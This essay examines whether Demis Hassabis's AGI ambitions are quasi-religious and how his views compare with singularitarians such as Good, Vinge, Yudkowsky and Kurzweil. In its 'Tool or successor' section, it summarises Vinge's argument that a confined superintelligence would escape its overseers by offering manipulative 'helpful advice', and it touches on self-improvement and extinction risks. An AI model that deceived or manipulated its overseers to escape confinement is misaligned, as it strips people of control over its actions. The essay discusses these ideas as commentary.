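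Hassabis could be sincere even though he often repeats the same stories about himself and has an image to protect. Some of what he told Mallaby, his biographer, was also bad for that image. Before one of their first meetings, he asked Mallaby to read *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted boy who saves humanity from aliens, and then said over dinner that this was how he saw himself. Mallaby told Ferriss that most people would not expose themselves like that to their own biographer.

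Knowles is mostly annoyed with Mallaby. He notes "a great many references to God" in a book about computer scientists and wonders whether Mallaby believes them or is livening up a dry subject. He thinks the references distract from a remarkable human life. Knowles does say that Hassabis regards AGI as a calling "bordering on the divine", but his complaint is about hype, and he points out that DeepMind is nowhere near a machine with godlike powers. The Guardian's reviewer also distinguished Hassabis's science from the industry's hype about building God.

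The Critic's review is the harshest. The reviewer describes the aim as a "God-like superintelligence", says that few serious practitioners expect AGI soon, and asks whether someone as clever as Hassabis can really believe in it. He names two distinguished doubters, Judea Pearl and Yann LeCun. But the wider field was more divided than that even before the recent advances. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, some 2,800 AI researchers gave, in aggregate, a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Hassabis may be wrong about 2030, but "delusion" is the wrong word for his belief that AGI is coming, because many of his colleagues share it and have arguments for it.

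### The case that AI ambitions resemble religion

Scholars of religion noticed the likeness well before Mallaby's book. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) makes the classic case, arguing that popular writers on robotics such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, the present world is bad, a new one is about to replace it, and the faithful will live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, this means copying minds into machines. Geraci's book came out in the year Hassabis founded DeepMind and is about an earlier generation. Hassabis's two-step plan does not involve copying minds into machines.

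In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, describes plainer cases of religious thinking about AI. One is Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of a godhead based on AI. Another is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from an internet forum in which a future AI torments everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Epstein thinks people fall back on such patterns because they fear death and want to control what they cannot. He does not name Hassabis or DeepMind in the essay.

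In a 2024 paper in First Monday, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL, drive the race to AGI. These include transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. The paper discusses DeepMind chiefly for the ties that its founders and investors had to these circles, but such ties are better evidence of who funded DeepMind than of what Hassabis believes. Its main charge is that the movements descend from eugenics, and the likeness to religion is a smaller part of the argument.

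Mallaby has a simpler explanation for the religious language. He told Ferriss that people use it because AI is so hard to think about, and religion is "the lexicon" for things too mysterious to understand. His best example is Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who burned an effigy of a malign AI in a fire pit at a staff retreat. The anthropologist Beth Singler is more critical. She tells Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that people take comfort in addressing the big questions while ignoring how religions have addressed them. That criticism hardly applies to Hassabis, who quotes Spinoza and knows the history of his questions.

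A belief's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. Astronomers expect the Sun to grow hotter until nothing can live on Earth, and religions have long predicted that the world will end in fire. The resemblance is still a reason to examine the basis for a belief, which in Hassabis's case means considering each religious-seeming feature of his plan separately.

### Five features of a religion

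The following features recur in the comparisons between AI and religion. No religion needs all of them, and some secular movements have several, so the useful question is which ones Hassabis's outlook has and how strongly:

- reverence for a higher being;
- salvation from death;
- a predicted end of the present age;
- a chosen mission;
- belief that goes beyond the evidence.

**A higher being.** Hassabis reveres the order of nature and possibly an intelligence behind it, but not AGI. Levandowski said that what engineers are going to create "will effectively be a god", and Hassabis has said nothing like that about AGI. He told Mallaby that AGI is "infinitely bigger than a company or a person", but he was talking about who should own it. He said humanity should run it, which people do not usually propose for something they worship.

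Hassabis's promise to end disease is a very large one, and the nearest he comes to offering salvation from death. But he expects to fulfil it through drugs that go through trials and don't require patients to have faith. DeepMind's original business plan was even more practical. As Barrington summarises it in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, problems such as stabilising the financial system and feeding a growing population were becoming too complex for human brains, and AGI was "the solution to this problem". The founders therefore did put the substance of "solve everything else" in writing in 2010, and they gave a practical reason for it. Barrington also describes building intelligence as "almost a religious act" for Hassabis, but that is a reviewer's interpretation of what Hassabis said many years later.

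Hassabis's ambition fits well with the religious belief that the present age will end. He expects AGI around 2030 and has said we stand in the foothills of the singularity. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reports his forecast that people will begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030. UnHerd's reviewer adds that he talks casually of mining asteroids and of a society without scarcity. But unlike believers in an apocalypse, who usually think God has guaranteed the outcome, Hassabis doesn't know how it will end. He told Time in 2023 that AI was close to being able to do deep damage to civilisation, and that many people experimenting with it didn't realise they were holding dangerous material.

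Hassabis has had the mission since he was about 17, and Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* calls AGI his life's goal. Peter Thiel told Mallaby that Hassabis was the kind of missionary founder who has one company in him. In August, Wright (2026) and Mallaby spent about a quarter of an hour of *Demis Hassabis and the Quest for AGI* discussing whether Hassabis has a "messiah complex". The best evidence for one is that he recognised himself in *Ender's Game*, though he read it at around 30, too late for it to have given him the idea. The parallel is less flattering than it sounds, because Ender's commanders choose him and deceive him, and he wipes out an entire species in what he believes is a training exercise.

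*Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's account of a plan Hassabis once had to gather an elite group of scientists at a secluded centre to build safe superintelligence. The reviewer thinks this conflicts with his wish to be a pure scientist, and that by trying to be both Einstein and Ender he does neither job fully. Many founders and politicians believe they have an important part to play. The belief would be messianic if they thought nobody else could play it. Hassabis plainly thinks he would do better than some of his rivals, and he told Mallaby that Sam Altman of OpenAI "seems like he's doing it for power". But he also worries about which institutions should control AGI, which would be odd if he thought only he could be trusted with it.

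The description of religion as belief beyond the evidence fitted Hassabis fairly well in 2010. AI programs could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph, yet he was sure he could build a general mind. He did have an argument, which Mallaby traces to Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. After reading it as a teenager, Hassabis concluded that computers would one day do whatever a brain can do. That is a reason to think AGI is possible, but not a basis for predicting when it will arrive. When partners at Thiel's fund asked what DeepMind's product would be, he took the question as a sign that they had not understood AGI.

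Since then he has changed his mind when the evidence changed. He paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models because he thought a system that learned only from words would not understand the real world. He reversed his position after GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and gave answers that looked intelligent. Mallaby told UX Magazine that Hassabis also tends to put AGI later than other heads of AI companies do, because he wants great discoveries to be left to make. If so, his wishes make his forecasts later, whereas someone longing for the new age would tend to predict it sooner. His forecast about the galaxy, however, goes well beyond any evidence, since no rocket available in 2030 could take people to another star within a lifetime.

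By this test, Hassabis has a mission, expects a new age, and has a reverence for nature that he comes close to calling religious. But he does not worship the machine, and he has adjusted his belief on the central question, whether AGI is possible, in response to evidence. "Quasi-religious" is therefore a fair description of why he does the work but a poor one of the plan.

### Whether a religious motive would matter

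Even if Hassabis's motive were entirely religious, as Johannes Kepler's was, that would not determine whether his claims are true. Kepler believed that God had laid out the heavens by geometry, and he spent years trying to fit the planets' orbits around five nested solids. The same conviction kept him working on Tycho Brahe's observations until he found that planets move in ellipses. His piety was behind both ideas, but only the ellipses fit the observations. Experiments settled DeepMind's claims about AlphaFold in the same way.

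A researcher's motives matter more when nobody can yet check his answer. Einstein's faith in a lawful universe served him well in relativity, but it also made him unwilling to accept that chance is basic to quantum mechanics, and later experiments went against the kind of theory he hoped for. Hassabis has a similar hope, since he suspects that something simpler and classical lies underneath quantum theory. Someone who feels there must be a reason the world is understandable will find this idea attractive, and should want better evidence for it than for a conclusion he would rather avoid.

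Hassabis's motive also matters to whether AGI should be built at all. Mallaby's book opens with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, telling the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he continued the research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". According to Mallaby, Hassabis feels that he *has* to understand reality. Someone who feels this way may be right about what AI can do but a poor judge of when to stop. Hassabis has called for caution, but he joined the race when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

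## How Hassabis's view compares with singularitarianism

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that people would one day realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The term is associated with singularitarianism, a movement with its own writings, hopes and predicted dates for the singularity. DeepMind found an early audience and its first big investor at the movement's main conference, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the movement's outlook Hassabis shares.

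### What singularitarians believe

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

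The argument depends on machines getting better at design faster than design gets harder. If each improvement were only half as large as the one before, their total would never exceed twice the first.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined it as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, networks, brain interfaces or biology. He did not assume the singularity would be good for people, and he listed human extinction among the possible results.

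The singularity became a cause as well as a prediction around 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who works towards it. He also required singularitarians to treat the event as natural rather than mystical, and to want it for everybody. Principles that were common in the movement but optional included "Apotheosis", the hope of endless life and growth for every human being, and opposition to suppressing new technologies. Yudkowsky now considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete, and he campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that others have since used the term more loosely.

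The best-known version of singularitarianism comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then redesign themselves ever faster. He expected that by 2045 people without enhancements would be unable to follow technical progress, but that most people would have tiny robots in their bloodstreams that had repaired their bodies and connected their brains to computers. He called death "a tragedy" and ageing a problem that people could now overcome.

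In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the dates and defined the Singularity itself as the merger with AI. His confidence comes from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. By his calculation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when the earlier book came out.

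### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference run by the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Hodson describes him stalling in the middle of his opening sentence before saying that he wanted to build AGI. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk beside ones by Yudkowsky and by his future co-founder Shane Legg. Hassabis has since said that he went partly to meet Peter Thiel, who backed the Summit, and that he won Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel then invested in DeepMind, but according to *Book review*, he declined to invest more by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and, surprisingly for that date, too mainstream.

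Hassabis spoke about neuroscience at the Summit. In an interview two days earlier, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said he wanted to find the brain's algorithms and implement them in whatever way suited silicon. He rejected whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain's wiring in detail, because he thought it was at least fifty years from producing AGI. Anyone who hoped to upload a particular person's mind would also need emulation.

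According to UnHerd's review of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis, unlike others at the Summit, did not know Kurzweil's books. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. A singleton here is a single careful project that builds AGI before anyone else.

This shared idea is more important than it sounds. Being first matters a great deal if the first AGI pulls away from all the others, as it could in Good's intelligence explosion, but little if AI improves gradually and a rival six months behind can catch up. Hassabis might have avoided relying on such a lead by recruiting nearly everyone capable of competing, and he did hope to bring the best researchers together. But the plan made most sense to people who expected a sudden leap in AI.

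The movement influenced Legg more directly. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he formed his view of AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would therefore become increasingly valuable, he reasoned, so researchers would look for them and probably find them. It should then become possible during the 2020s to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, which he expected to make AGI possible.

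The first part of this came true with large language models. The reasoning was good and had nothing to do with immortality or nanorobots. Legg took Kurzweil's forecasting method and could leave the rest, so DeepMind had some of Kurzweil's thinking from the beginning, even though Hassabis had not read him.

### The foothills of the singularity

Hassabis explained his phrase several times in the following weeks. At Stanford, McDowell records, he said that AGI would be so transformative that it would effectively begin "a new human era", and that this era was what he meant by the singularity. He said it in 2026 because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had become useful. At the Royal Society, in *AI and science with Demis Hassabis*, he used "AGI" for the technology and "singularity" for its effect on science, the economy and society as a whole. He told Axios in *DeepMind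 CEO* that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing.

These accounts are compatible, since a person can mean a word and also choose it to get attention. They include no intelligence explosion or merger with machines, but they keep part of Vinge's idea that nobody can see past the singularity. In January, Hassabis said on a podcast from the World Economic Forum that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory". The image of foothills suggests a long climb, whereas Vinge thought the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye". The image is closer to the view of Kurzweil, who expected people to get there through many small steps, each of which would look harmless.

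This meaning is so broad that anyone who expects AGI by about 2030 and thinks it will matter a lot could agree with the remark. Hassabis is more specific when he says that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, in a decade rather than a century. In nineteenth-century Britain, output per person grew by roughly 1% a year. To fit a hundred years of that growth into ten, an economy would have to grow by more than 10% a year, without counting the tenfold greater impact. No rich country has kept that up for a decade. At Stanford he was "a little bit astounded" that economists ask where AI is showing up in GDP, but they are right to look there, because his own forecast implies that GDP should reflect it.

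### When AGI will arrive

Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI moved closer during 2026. In January he stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. In May he expected it in 2030, give or take a year, and told Axios that 2029 was possible. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that he expected it within two to three years and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

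| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not in the twentieth century |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | AI that passes the Turing test by 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity in 2045 |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level AGI, with a mean estimate of 2028 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade |
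| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI within two to three years |

The October estimate runs from late 2028 to late 2029, which matches the date Kurzweil has defended since 1999 for a machine passing the Turing test. A machine passes if people who exchange text with it cannot tell it from a human. Hassabis's forecast is bolder because he requires AGI to be able to invent something like general relativity, which a machine would not need to do to pass even Kurzweil's strict version of the test. Hassabis also puts the start of the singularity about fifteen years earlier than Kurzweil does, because he considers AGI enough to begin it.

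Hassabis and Kurzweil's agreement on 2029 is weaker evidence than if they had reached the date independently, because Legg got his forecast partly from Kurzweil, and Hassabis has worked with Legg since before DeepMind existed. But Hassabis did have new reasons to move his own date in 2026, mainly the progress of agents.

### Self-improvement and the race

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at design. Hassabis is less certain, and said at Davos that it "remains to be seen" whether AI can improve itself without a human in the loop. He argued that a computer can check code or a proof quickly, but someone may have to run an experiment to find out whether a chemical compound works. In May he told Axios that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on self-improvement and that it carried risks. He described what he had seen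 so far as a "soft" kind, in which coding agents made human engineers more productive.

Hassabis's point about experiments is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would quickly cure disease, but a weaker reason to doubt the explosion itself. Researchers use computers to test new ways of training AI. Large tests are slow and expensive, but they do not require waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. AI could therefore improve itself rapidly while the speed of clinical trials still limited medical progress.

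Hassabis often says that the future is "still to be written", and complained at Stanford that some of his peers are "way too certain". This is a break with Kurzweil, who points out that computing kept getting cheaper through depression and two world wars, but other singularitarians were less sure. Yudkowsky wrote that the better world he hoped for could "never be a promise". Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable if it was possible at all, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever has it. But he thought people might still influence how it turned out, just as a small push can decide where an avalanche goes.

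Hassabis's position is very similar to Vinge's. He told the Stanford students that the genie is "not going back in the bottle", and he describes the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by releasing its systems sooner than is safe. So he sees the arrival of AGI as nearly settled, but its consequences as still open. He is more hopeful than Vinge about government. Vinge argued that a country which banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. Hassabis wants regulation, as long as it can adapt as fast as the technology does.

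### Tool or successor

Hassabis wants the first AGI systems to be tools. Vinge had already rejected that idea, writing that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail, and asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He also argued that building rules into the machine would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the version without them.

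That last argument is hard for Hassabis to dismiss, because his prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. If caution slows a company down, it may also make the company's machine less useful. He could answer that customers won't want an AI that ignores instructions, which is true as long as the disobedience is easy to notice. According to a summary of his Royal Society remarks, he accepts that researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, so for now "tool" describes what he hopes to build.

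When a student at Stanford asked what AI should not touch, Hassabis said people should first use the tools to define consciousness rigorously. Society would then decide whether to cross what he called a "second Rubicon" and make machines that seem conscious. He doubts that today's systems are conscious, and thinks intelligence does not require consciousness.

A company can decide whether its chatbot talks as if it were conscious, but until somebody knows what produces consciousness, it can't decide in the same way whether the chatbot is conscious. In the same answer, Hassabis described human minds as approximate Turing machines, meaning general-purpose computers. If he is right, and if consciousness comes from the right sort of computation, then a machine with every cognitive ability of the human mind might be conscious without anyone having chosen it.

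Kurzweil looks forward to machines that expand human consciousness, but Hassabis is more cautious and would rather leave consciousness alone until people understand it.

### Death, merger and the stars

Kurzweil wants people to be able to live indefinitely. Hassabis hopes to cure all disease, and he told Wired in 2025 that he expected AGI to bring longer and healthier lives. How close his goal is to Kurzweil's depends on whether he counts ageing as a disease. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. Even a long series of cures would therefore fall well short of Kurzweil's goal unless scientists could also slow ageing.

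At Stanford, Hassabis did not mention uploading minds or merging with machines, even when he talked about the next thirty years, though one conversation is thin evidence of what he thinks about either. He said he expects people to need new economics after AGI, and then "great philosophers" to work out meaning and purpose. These are the needs of people much like those alive today. Kurzweil, by contrast, answers the worry that a very long life would be boring by proposing to make people far more intelligent.

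Hassabis and Kurzweil sound alike on wealth and space. Hassabis expects a world without scarcity, and at Stanford he said that people would use the resources of the solar system and travel to the stars within ten to thirty years if the technology goes well. Kurzweil's timeline is slower. He thought intelligence might fill the universe within a couple of centuries, and only if wormholes allowed a way round the speed of light. But he wants something stranger from space. In the last of his six stages of history, intelligence spreads outwards and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", material organised to compute as densely as possible.

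Hassabis argues that abundance would put humanity in a "non-zero sum world" for the first time, and that no existing economic system would suit it. The first claim is wrong, since trade has made both sides better off for thousands of years. Some things, such as political power and houses with a view of Central Park, would also stay scarce however much machines produced. But he is right that somebody has to decide who benefits. Kurzweil expected falling prices to spread most of the benefits, as they did with mobile phones. Hassabis thinks it would be wrong for a few companies or countries to keep the gains, and says that society needs concrete plans now.

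### A difference of substance or tone

There is a good case that Hassabis is a singularitarian who dislikes the label. He expects AGI when Kurzweil does, and expects it to bring abundance, the end of disease and travel to the stars. He also meets the definition in *The Singularitarian Principles*, because he thinks building AGI is desirable and has spent his career on it. In it, Yudkowsky explicitly includes people who see the Singularity as a means to a greater end, and those who use the word to mean drastic change from faster technological progress. Hassabis might object that AGI only has to match the human mind, but an AGI that ran much faster than a brain, in thousands of copies, would be superhuman in what Vinge called the weak sense.

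The strongest argument that Hassabis differs from singularitarians in substance concerns what should become of people. Kurzweil wants people to merge with their machines, while Hassabis wants them to stay in charge of the machines and decide together later about anything beyond that. His uncertainty distinguishes him less, because Vinge and Yudkowsky were also uncertain.

The two outlooks also lead to different views on speed. Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, partly because about 150,000 people die every day. The slower path that Hassabis says he would have preferred might have delayed AGI by ten years, during which nearly 550 million people would die at that rate. Someone who believed AGI would soon end death would find that delay almost unbearable. Hassabis treats it as a minor drawback, so he evidently doesn't see AGI as a rescue from death that more people miss with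 each day of delay.

A singularitarian could accept the same delay for a different reason, that a badly built superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky later adopted that view and now wants a much longer delay than Hassabis does. Hassabis's patience therefore sets him apart from Kurzweil and the Yudkowsky of 2000, but not from everyone who takes the singularity seriously.
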